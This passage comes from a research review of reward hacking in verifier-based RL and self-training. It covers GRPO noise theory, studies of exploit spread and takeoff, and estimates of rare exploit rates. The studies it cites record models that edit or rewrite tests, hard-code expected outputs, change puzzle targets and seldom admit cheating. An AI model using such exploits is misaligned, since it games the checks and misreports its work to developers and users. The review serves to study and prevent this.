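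GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. LiveCodeBench tasks are self-contained programming puzzles, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those whose tests had one wrong value. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised particular tests, counted how often a function had been called, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

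These were evaluations of finished models, but a developer who collected passing attempts on such tasks would get a training set containing only exploits. Real training sets can include similar tasks by accident. Rao and colleagues show a problem that asks for two values but has only one in its answer key. If 5% of problems were impossible and the developer allowed unlimited retries, at least 5% of the kept data would be exploits, even if the model used the exploit very rarely.

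Zhong and colleagues also found that retrying can make cheating more common. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38%. They suggest that models become more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail, though extra submissions also give a model more chances to make a cheat work. Their explanation fits the behavior of the teacher model o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. It is also consistent with *Breaking Bad* (2026), which measured how strongly a model's internal activity represented a task as going badly. On ImpossibleBench, this signal was stronger when models cheated than in comparable runs that failed honestly. If failure prompts cheating, x is higher on hard problems than the mixed example assumes, so the example understates the exploit share.

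Zhong and colleagues, however, found more cheating on the impossible versions of tasks that were originally easier. They point out that even a shortcut may require understanding a large codebase, so on hard tasks an exploit may be harder to find or less likely to work. In the mixed set, if the exploit passed only 20% of the time on hard problems, its share of the accepted samples for those problems would drop from 50% to 17%. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight models on twenty tasks, found instead that more of the models tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of their ability. It is still unclear how difficulty affects how often models try to cheat, but hard problems favour an exploit as long as its pass rate falls less steeply than that of honest solutions.

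Later work shows that training can raise cheating on impossible tasks and that newer models still cheat on them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning in coding environments that rewarded exploits. Its cheating rate on the impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, which were not in its training, rose from 3% to 38%. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its 120 runs on a different set of 20 impossible coding tasks. The three models reported together in that paper clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of their cheating runs, so a developer could not rely on such admissions to remove exploits from the data.

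### What a cap on samples per problem does

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a low cap on accepted samples per problem shrinks the data set, while a high cap skews it towards easy tasks.

A cap on samples kept per problem does protect against a single badly tested problem. If that problem's tests accept anything, all 64 attempts pass, but a cap of one keeps only one of these potentially bad samples.

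Capping the number of accepted samples per problem can raise the exploit share when the exploit works on every problem. With 64 attempts at each problem in the mixed set, an easy problem yields about 58 accepted samples and a hard one yields 1.3 on average. A cap of 10, as in ReST-EM, removes most of the samples from easy problems and almost none from hard ones. This raises the exploit share from 1.4% to 2.6%, and a cap of one raises it to 8.6%, as in the table.

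Excluding the hardest problems works in the opposite direction. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) drops problems that the model never solves in a fixed number of tries, partly to keep erroneous attempts out of the training data. But a problem with no passes contributes no accepted samples, and the risk comes from problems that pass once in many tries. Requiring at least two passes in eight tries before keeping one sample would lower the exploit share in the mixed set from 2.9% to 1.2%, but it would also discard about 99% of the hard problems.

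## Do random checking errors behave differently from an exploitable flaw?

The growth factor a/s compares an exploit with honest effort, and the same rule can compare wrong work with correct work. Filtering multiplies the odds of a wrong attempt by FPR/TPR, which is 1/20 for the earlier verifier with a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 5%. Wrong work becomes a smaller share of the attempts whenever the verifier accepts it less often than correct work. If that held in every round, false positives would slow training without making the final result worse.

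Rad and colleagues reach the same dividing line for GRPO, the common RLVR algorithm, on the assumption that the verifier's errors are random.

### Random errors under GRPO

GRPO scores each attempt 1 or 0, then makes those above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. Let p be the share of attempts that are wrong. The average score q is then TPR − J × p, where

J = TPR − FPR

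Statisticians call J "Youden's index." It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect work at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts incorrect work at a higher rate.

On average, a correct attempt scores J × p above the group's mean and a wrong one scores J × (1 − p) below it. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, σ = √(q(1 − q)), which leaves a gap of J/σ between correct and wrong attempts. The training step lowers the logarithm of the odds of a wrong attempt by this gap times p(1 − p), because the model can only compare the two kinds of attempt if it produces both. Turning a change in log-odds into a change in p brings in a second factor of p(1 − p). With η for the learning rate, the result is:

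rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

The sign of the right-hand side depends only on J, so there are three regimes. If J is positive, the share of wrong work falls towards zero. If J is zero, training does not systematically push p up or down, and p drifts. If J is negative, the share of wrong work grows until wrong work dominates.

The size of J affects how fast the model improves. By this equation, a model that fails 80% of the time improves 89% as fast with the same verifier as it would with a perfect one. If the verifier also rejects half of the correct attempts, J drops to 0.45 and the speed to 52%. Rad and colleagues conclude that as long as J stays above zero, noise changes how fast the model learns but not where it ends up.

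The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. They used unit tests to get the true verdict on each program, then flipped some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first try.

| J | TPR | FPR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% |
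| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the prediction in every row. The equation suggests that the two rows with J = 0.3 differ because their verifiers move σ in opposite directions, and a smaller σ means faster learning. When most attempts are wrong, the verifier that makes only false positives raises σ (here from about 0.33 to 0.44), while the one that makes only false negatives lowers it to about 0.19. At the model's starting accuracy, learning should therefore be about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives.

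The experiment is weaker evidence about the end point, because all the noisy runs were still behind the clean one when training stopped. Rad and colleagues take no position on where those runs would have finished. If training includes a KL penalty, a common term that keeps the model close to a reference version of itself, their theory predicts that wrong work instead settles at a level above zero, which depends on J. Gupta and Joshi use this result to explain why random errors lowered final accuracy in some other experiments.

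### How much random error can training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 MBPP problems and evaluated it on 90 others. In their main experiments, they flipped every test result for some groups of attempts. With 20% of groups flipped, the average score from two late evaluations was within one percentage point of the clean runs' 0.890. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the loss could be larger. With 30% flipped, the average score was about two points below the clean runs. With 40% flipped, the best score reached during training fell from 0.900 to 0.817.

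Flipping a whole group reverses the sign of every attempt's weight, so flipping a fraction r of groups multiplies the correct average update by 1 − 2r, which is J. Flipping individual attempts does more damage because it scrambles their order within the group. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with whole-group flips.

The researchers also varied the two error rates separately. The table shows the best validation score for 16 of their 25 settings. Its rows give the false negative rate (FNR), the share of correct attempts that the verifier rejects.

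| FNR | FPR 0.05 | FPR 0.15 | FPR 0.30 | FPR 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.892 | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 0.15 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
| 0.30 | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 0.50 | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

Scores barely change until the false positive and false negative rates are both high. However, Plesner and colleagues warn that the table can't show which type of error is worse. For each group, one random draw determined whether all passes became failures, and a second determined whether all failures became passes. If only one of these happened, every attempt in the group got the same score, so the model learned nothing about correctness from it. If both happened, the signal was reversed. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the chances of these outcomes, so cells with the rates swapped should match. They differ by up to 2.6 points, which gives a rough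 idea of how much a single run varies by chance. Every setting used the same random seed.

In the bottom right corner, J is zero, but the score is far above the model's starting score of 0.487. Training still penalized answers without a code block, so the model could learn to format its answers.

Some models are less tolerant of noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment that flipped the rewards for a fixed percentage of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

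*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two corrections for random errors. One replaces each reward r with (r − FPR)/J, which equals the true reward on average. The other needs only the false negative rate. In one test, the verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. J was positive for both formats, but uncorrected training lowered a small model's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%. The corrected runs reached 31.2% and 31.9%.

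The corrections assume that among correct attempts, and likewise among incorrect ones, the verifier's errors don't depend on what the model wrote. Cai and colleagues show that if they do, an extra term remains, the covariance between the error and the direction in which the attempt pushes the model. This term matters when there is an exploit, because training reinforces the same text that fools the verifier.

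Plesner and colleagues generated new random noise each time a problem came up, so the model had no consistent error to learn. They also tried replacing the unit tests with language models as judges, whose mistakes can depend on the code. The model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell to 0.652 while the judge's ratings kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct code. The researchers ran each judge only once, and the results don't show whether the model had found an exploit.

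### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to verifiers with known flaws. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B on decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for 500 steps with DAPO, a close relative of GRPO, using new questions at every step. They set the difficulty so that both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier.

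Random errors occur at a constant rate during training. Systematic errors depend on the question and the output, so the model can learn to trigger or avoid them, which changes their rate.

They distinguish three ways a flawed verifier can affect training. In a delay, the true score lags behind the score from clean training but ends up close to it. In a plateau, the true score rises and then levels off too low. In a collapse, it eventually falls. The table shows how many of 500 new questions the trained models solved on a single try, averaged over 16 attempts per question.

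| Flaw in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | – |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects a common answer format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
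| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

Random errors hurt OLMo more than the word "delay" suggests, at least within 500 steps. But accepting half of all wrong answers at random did far less harm than accepting only those that contained a particular word. The same broad pattern appeared with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

Systematic false negatives were fairly harmless because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated words until the language detector stopped classifying its answers as English. Both then improved at arithmetic.

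Training plateaued when the verifier tolerated near misses. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer the model still produced, and nearly all attempts in a group had the same score. GRPO learns from score differences within a group, so learning stopped. The model still kept its arithmetic skill because getting close to the answer requires most of the same work as getting it right.

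Egashira and colleagues then halved the tolerated range, accepting near misses only above the true value, or only below it. This verifier accepts strictly fewer wrong answers, so its FPR starts lower, but the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo. Choosing the verifier with the lower starting FPR would therefore have meant choosing the more harmful one. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range trains the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

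The two trigger words had different effects because they led to different behaviour. Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then mostly solved the sum correctly. Models rewarded for "python" wrote Python code, which was never run, and made up its output. One of these models gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

The "python" flaw did less damage when it was less reliable. When the word worked only 80% of the time, neither model fully collapsed. Qwen began to collapse but started recovering after about step 100. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the flaw and training was close to normal. This fits the growth factor a/s. Honest attempts can reach a pass rate of about 0.9 on this task, so an exploit that passes half the time has an advantage only early on.

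A systematic flaw can also be hard to exploit. When the verifier accepted any answer whose length fell in a certain range, the models mostly failed to hit the range reliably, and the flaw only delayed training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the flaw triggered by that word had no effect on it.

### Which triggers spread?

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger. They take the attempts that contain the trigger t, a set they call S_t, and average the weights that GRPO would give those attempts under a perfect verifier:

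C(t) = (1/|S_t|) × sum of A*(y) over all attempts y in S_t

Here |S_t| is the number of attempts in the set and A*(y) is the weight of attempt y. For example, in a group of four attempts with two correct, each correct attempt has weight +1 and each wrong one has weight −1. A phrase that appears in both correct attempts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about +0.33. A positive value means the phrase tends to appear in correct attempts.

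The researchers measured this for three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's outputs before training. They then ran about 60 training runs, each with a verifier that accepted anything containing one particular phrase. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
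| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that came with correct work spread and produced a plateau, even if they started out fairly rare. For phrases that came with wrong work, the result depended on how common they were. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. With "let me verify", it stopped using the phrase and learned to solve the sums about as well as under a perfect verifier. Rare phrases that came with wrong work generally became rarer during training and did no harm, although the verifier always accepted answers containing them.

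The selection rule doesn't predict this, because under that rule a strategy that always passes can never lose share. Part of the explanation may be that a GRPO update gives little weight to rare behaviour. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified setting, wrong rewards have little effect over a limited training time if they fall on outputs that are improbable at the start. This holds even if the update accounts for every possible output, because each output's effect is proportional to its probability. The longer the training, the rarer the output must be for the guarantee to apply.

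That explains only why a rare trigger might fail to grow. Shang and colleagues' equations suggest a reason it would shrink, which is that training on one output also changes the probability of similar outputs. If most attempts that resemble those with "let me verify" are wrong and the verifier rejects them, training can make the phrase less likely too. The selection rule omits this effect because it treats strategies as separate.

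An exploit such as overwriting the test file replaces the work, so its conditional advantage would be negative. These results suggest that it would either fade or cause a collapse, depending on how common it is at the start. But even the rarer phrases tested began at around 5%, and the models could learn to do the task honestly.

### Why one value of J can't describe an exploit

The kind of wrong answers the verifier accepts can explain both sets of results. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are correct and 80% are wrong, and 1% of the wrong ones are exploits. The verifier accepts every exploit, no other wrong attempts, and 90% of correct attempts. The FPR is then 1% and J is 0.89, which looks excellent.

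Training removes ordinary errors because they never pass the verifier. The table shows how this changes J. To isolate the effect, it keeps exploits fixed at 0.8% of all attempts.

| Correct | Ordinary errors | Exploits | FPR | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20.0% | 79.2% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.89 |
| 92.0% | 7.2% | 0.8% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 98.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 100% | −0.10 |

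The verifier's acceptance rate for each kind of attempt stays constant across rounds, but its overall FPR rises because exploits make up a growing fraction of the wrong attempts. With purely random errors, the FPR would have stayed at 1% and J at 0.89.

Rad and colleagues allow for changing error rates, and say that their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment. Someone who measured J repeatedly would see it fall below zero. But their model with several kinds of wrong answer assumes that the verifier accepts them all equally often. If so, and if J is positive, no kind of wrong answer can pull ahead of the others. An exploit breaks that assumption. Gupta and Joshi list a comparable theory for exploitable errors as an open problem.

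An exploit can spread slowly even when J falls. In the last row of the table, pure filtering would multiply the exploit's odds by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, per round. GRPO would start even more slowly, because the rate of change contains the factor [p(1 − p)]². At a share of 0.8%, the equation gives growth, in percentage points, over a thousand times slower than at 50%. A training run could easily end before anyone noticed the exploit.

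### What if an exploit only ties with correct work?

If the verifier in the example accepted all correct attempts, exploits and correct work would pass at the same rate, and filtering would not change the ratio between them.

Rad and colleagues find that under GRPO, the most common of several equally rewarded modes at the start displaces the others. Each update raises a mode's internal score in proportion to the mode's current share of attempts. If 30% of attempts use one correct method, 1% use the exploit and 69% fail, the correct method's score rises 30 times as fast as the exploit's. In their model, with all failures counted as one mode, the exploit would fall to about 0.2% of attempts by the time failures had dropped to 1%, compared with about 3.2% under filtering. Rad and colleagues also describe a variant of the update that penalises each step for moving away from the current model.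 Like filtering, this variant keeps the ratio between equally rewarded modes unchanged.

An exploit can be the most common way of passing even when most passing attempts are correct. If the 30% of correct attempts were spread evenly over 60 different solution methods, each method would have a share of 0.5%, less than the exploit's 1%. The equation would then favour the exploit. This could happen because correct programs can differ a great deal, while a command that overwrites the test file looks much the same every time.

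## How rare can an exploit be and still take over?

Before training can reinforce an exploit, the model has to produce it at least once. Suppose the model uses the exploit in 1 of every 100,000 attempts on average, and the developer collects 10,000 attempts per round. The probability that none of them uses the exploit is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%, so each round has about a 9.5% chance of containing it. The growth factor doesn't matter until the exploit appears, because even an exploit that always passes has no effect on a training set that doesn't contain it.

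The instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", even though that word would have fooled its verifier every time. If Egashira and colleagues gave that run their usual 500 steps of 256 attempts, the model made 128,000 attempts without finding the exploit.

### How chance can remove an exploit

An exploit that appears once may still disappear by chance. If an exploit always passes, honest attempts pass half the time, and each round has 10,000 attempts, then a single use of the exploit enters the training data alongside about 5,000 honest attempts. A model that matches those data uses the exploit in about 1 of 5,000 attempts, so the next round contains two exploits on average, with a 13.5% chance of none. If there are none, a model that exactly imitates the data never uses the exploit again.

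The exploit can also die out a few rounds later, while there are still only a few copies. Let g be the growth factor and q the probability that an exploit starting from one copy eventually disappears. The copy leaves a random number of copies in the next round, g on average, and the exploit disappears only if the line from each of them dies out. For an exploit that always passes, this gives

q = e^(−g(1 − q))

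| Growth factor | Chance of loss from one copy | Chance of loss from ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 82% | 14% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 1% |
| 2 | 20% | under 0.001% |
| 4.2 | 1.6% | under 0.001% |

So an exploit can still disappear even if its growth factor is above 1, and one that starts from a single copy with a factor of 1.1 usually does.

Collecting more attempts makes this kind of loss less likely. If the exploit's share is 1 in 100,000 and its growth factor is 2, it has a 7.7% chance of both appearing in a round of 10,000 attempts and surviving afterwards. The chance rises to 55% with 100,000 attempts and to over 99.9% with a million.

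More rounds make the exploit more likely to appear only if the model keeps a small probability of using it after a round with no examples. If that probability stays the same, ten rounds of 10,000 attempts give the same 55% chance of the exploit appearing at least once as one round of 100,000. If the model imitates its training data exactly, an exploit missing from the first round can't appear later, so the chance stays at 7.7% however many rounds follow. Real training probably falls between these cases because the model doesn't match its data exactly, but training on honest solutions could also make the exploit rarer.

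In some experiments, runs with the same setup have ended differently. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports five runs of a Gemma model trained with DPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another. In three runs, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no significant change in accuracy, while the other two showed no such rise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. Luck in the first sample can't explain all of these differences, because in the Gemma runs the judge already accepted 54% of wrong answers before training, which gave the model plenty of false positives to learn from.

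Making an exploit more familiar to the model can reduce the role of luck in whether a run learns it. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a Llama model with reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, and some runs never learned to cheat. After they trained the model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, nearly every run was cheating within 10 to 15 steps.

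### How many rewards does a takeover need?

In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues' GRPO experiments with planted patterns, the first pattern to take off had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it did. No pattern took off within the 300 training steps if it would have earned the starting model fewer than about 1.9 rewards per step, which is about 0.75% of the 256 attempts in each step.

The patterns were far rarer before the researchers planted them. Only 19 of the base model's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns. Even if the judge accepted every match, this would give at most 0.03 rewards per step. None of the three runs without planted examples led to exploitation.

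That doesn't show that longer training would be safe. The researchers found that the time to takeoff was roughly inversely proportional to the starting rate of rewards. If we extend their fitted curve and treat the 14 patterns as one that the judge always accepts, takeoff comes after about 11,000 steps, nearly forty times the length of their runs. The fit may not hold that far beyond the data.

### Countdown-Code: an exploit from a teacher model

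A model doesn't have to find an exploit by luck if its training data already contain one. In Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle from Khalifa and colleagues, the model returns both the solution file and the test file. It can cheat by rewriting the test or by changing the puzzle's numbers or target to fit an expression it already has.

The researchers score every attempt in two ways. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test file accepts the answer, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. An attempt that earns the proxy reward but not the true one counts as cheating. The researchers train on the proxy reward plus a small reward for correct formatting, and use the true reward only for measurement.

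The researchers first trained eight small Qwen and Llama models directly with GRPO. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The 3B model ended up cheating about 60% of the time, always by changing the target. In one puzzle with a target of 57, it found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175.

The researchers then fine-tuned the six other models on the o4-mini solutions that had passed the test, about 190 of which (1.2%) were cheats. The models still cheated at a rate near zero afterward. But even a very low rate can produce exploits for training to reinforce. If each GRPO step used 32 puzzles with 8 attempts each, as the settings suggest, a cheating rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce an exploit about every four steps.

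During GRPO on 4,000 new puzzles, the cheating rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%, and their true reward fell. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always chose its most likely next token, and on 85.0% with ordinary random sampling. When it cheated, it almost always rewrote the test, a method that also appeared in o4-mini's examples. When the researchers removed the roughly 190 cheating examples before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout GRPO.

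The other models cheated less. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. Gupta and Joshi count only two of the six fine-tuned models as having learned to cheat.

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether resistant models had simply seen too few cheats by fine-tuning three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats. Cheating started latest with the 5% sets. Llama 3.2 3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three proportions, so the proportion affected only how soon it reached that rate. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40% when 5% of the examples were cheats, but both reached 45–52% with the larger proportions.

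The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B's cheating rate stayed below 20% with about 190 cheats in the original data, but reached 80% with 100 cheats in the 5% set. The original set also contained about eight times as many honest examples, which may have strengthened the honest strategy. That could also explain why Qwen2.5-3B cheated less after fine-tuning on the 5% set than after GRPO alone.

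This experiment shows that a developer can't infer how rare an exploit is from how the student behaved before it saw the teacher's data. It doesn't show a 1.2% share growing over several rounds of self-training, because the students went through one step of distillation (training on another model's output) and then RLVR.

Training on one exploit can also make others more common. The researchers tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and used another model to judge which passing solutions were cheats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share judged to be cheats rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after GRPO. The trained models often hard-coded the visible tests' expected answers, which is a different exploit from rewriting the test.

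### Planted words and their starting frequency

Starting frequency is easier to study when the exploit is a single word. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, for 100 steps of 128 attempts each. In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a reward, not mentioned in the prompt, whenever a chosen word appeared.

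| Word | Starting frequency | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to take over, but rarer ones take longer. Above a frequency of about 1%, each doubling in frequency shortened the takeover by roughly 3 to 5 steps. Words below that frequency took longer than this pattern would predict. This fits the earlier point that a gradient step has little effect on behaviour the model rarely produces.

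All six starting frequencies are multiples of 1 in 640, so they may come from samples of 640 stories. If so, "Tuesday" appeared once, and its true frequency could easily have been several times higher or lower. Some words also suit the task better than others, and "copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in "copper key". When the model learned to include "Tuesday", its stories also changed in other ways, with "iron" appearing in 20 percentage points more of them.

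Even at 0.16%, the model would write "Tuesday" about once every five steps. An exploit that occurs in 1 in 100,000 attempts would have only a 12% chance of appearing at all in a run of this length. The experiment therefore supports the claim for behaviour that appears about once in several hundred attempts, but provides little evidence about much rarer exploits.

The hidden word also differs from a false pass in how it earns its reward. In Prime Intellect's main setup, with w for the weight of the hidden reward, an attempt scores

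(1 − w) × task score + w × hidden score

The hidden score is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, so adding the word raises the total by w even when the model does the task perfectly, as long as the word doesn't lower the task score. By contrast, a false pass gets only the same reward as an honest solution, so its advantage disappears once honest attempts nearly always pass.

### Does task difficulty change the outcome?

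In a second set of runs, Prime Intellect used the hidden word "silver" and asked for short texts that met up to nine requirements, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. They kept the prompts the same and varied how they calculated the task score.

| Task score | How the score behaved | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All requirements at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
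| Only the easiest requirement | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one requirement | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the task score could not improve, either because the task was too hard or because the model had already mastered it. If every attempt in a group gets the same task score, only the hidden word determines which attempts rank higher. When the task score still varies, it also affects the update, so the word has less influence. Each setting has only one figure, so the smaller differences could be chance.

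In another run, Prime Intellect added a rule that no word could contain the letter "v", which ruled out "silver", but the word spread more readily. The researchers' explanation is that the rule capped the task score, and once that score stopped improving, the model could increase its reward only through the hidden reward. Telling the model not to write about metals also backfired. The word took off at step 41, compared with step 64 without the instruction. The researchers suggest that the instruction's mention of metals made the model more likely to write "silver".

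Lyu and colleagues also found that difficulty matters, but in their experiment easy problems protected the model. They compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, a pattern spread on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Early in training, the exploitable judges accepted only 19–23% of all attempts on hard problems, compared with 61–67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore stood out more from its group on hard problems and received about 2.6 times as much weight as on easy ones.

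The different rewards can explain the disagreement over easy tasks. A model that already solves most problems gains little from a false pass, but it can still collect a bonus for "silver". Lyu and colleagues' result is therefore more relevant to verifier false positives, although their hard and easy problems differed in their mix of sources as well as in difficulty.

### Estimating a rate that is too low to observe

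If an exploit appears once in 100,000 attempts, measuring its rate directly takes several hundred thousand attempts. EleutherAI tried a shortcut called importance sampling, which makes the exploit appear more often and then corrects the estimated rate to account for the increase.

The researchers write the opening words of the model's reasoning, choosing openings that tend to lead to an exploit. The model writes the rest, and they count how often it cheats. They weight each exploit by p/q, where p is the probability that the model would write that opening itself and q is the probability that the source of the openings produces it. For example, suppose the source writes a certain opening one time in ten, the model would write it one time in 100,000, and 40% of the continuations cheat. Exploits that begin this way then occur in 4 of every million ordinary attempts.

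The method needs openings that the model could plausibly have written itself. EleutherAI got them from a "donor", a copy of the same model that the researchers had fine-tuned on exploits without reasoning. At the first checkpoint, the donor's openings, depending on their length, led to exploits in 4% to 19% of continuations. Openings that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote did so in less than 1%.

The researchers tested the estimates while fine-tuning GPT-OSS 20B on exploits, and compared them with the rates they measured by sampling the model normally:

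| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

At the first checkpoint, the estimate was too low by a factor of about 100,000. It became reasonably close only when exploits were common enough to count directly, and then it rose above 100%, which is impossible. An early estimate could be dangerously reassuring. Over 100,000 attempts, the first estimate implies almost no chance of seeing an exploit, while the measured rate implies about 29 exploits.

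The method missed the accidental exploits that were most common early in training, because the donor's openings steered the model towards deliberate cheating from the start. The estimates therefore rested on one to ten successful exploits, whose weights varied enormously.

Changes in the estimate were more informative than its level. EleutherAI used the slope over the first few checkpoints to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10%. By about step 14, all 6 that did had higher slopes than all 10 that didn't. But 8 of those 10 cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the test mostly showed that the slope could distinguish exploit training from other training. The researchers also used fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether the slope could warn a developer during a real run, where the same data may or may not lead to cheating.

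### Is there a rarity floor?

The claim that any exploit will eventually spread seems to conflict with the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, in which "let me verify" faded although the verifier always accepted it. That phrase initially appeared in 5.9% of outputs, while "Tuesday" initially appeared in 0.16% of stories and spread to nearly half. Rarity can't explain the difference, since the rarer exploit was the one that spread. The amount of training can't explain it either, because the runs with phrases lasted up to three times as many steps, with twice as many attempts per step.

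The difference in reward is a better explanation. A correct sum passed with or without "let me verify", so the phrase added less and less reward as the model learned arithmetic, while "Tuesday" kept earning its bonus. "Let me verify" also tended to appear in wrong answers, whereas a story can contain "Tuesday" and still be good. An exploit that overwrites a test file is closer to "let me verify", because it earns only an ordinary pass and replaces the honest work.

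Training length matters for exploits that grow slowly. In an earlier project, EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with reinforcement learning on coding problems whose verifiers had known flaws, and put hints about the flaws in the problem descriptions. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. Step counts are only a rough guide for comparing such experiments, because the size of each update also differs. For example, Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues.

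The risk from an exploit that makes up 1 in 100,000 attempts therefore depends on how many attempts a run samples. On average, the exploit would appear about 0.1 times in one of Prime Intellect's runs, 0.8 times in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, and 1,000 times in a run with 100 million attempts. The risk also depends on when the exploit first appears. Under repeated filtering, a single exploit that always passes has a 20% chance of dying out if it first appears when half of honest attempts pass. If it first appears when 95% of them pass, that chance is about 90%, because its growth factor is only 1.05.

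## What happened when models were trained this way for several rounds?

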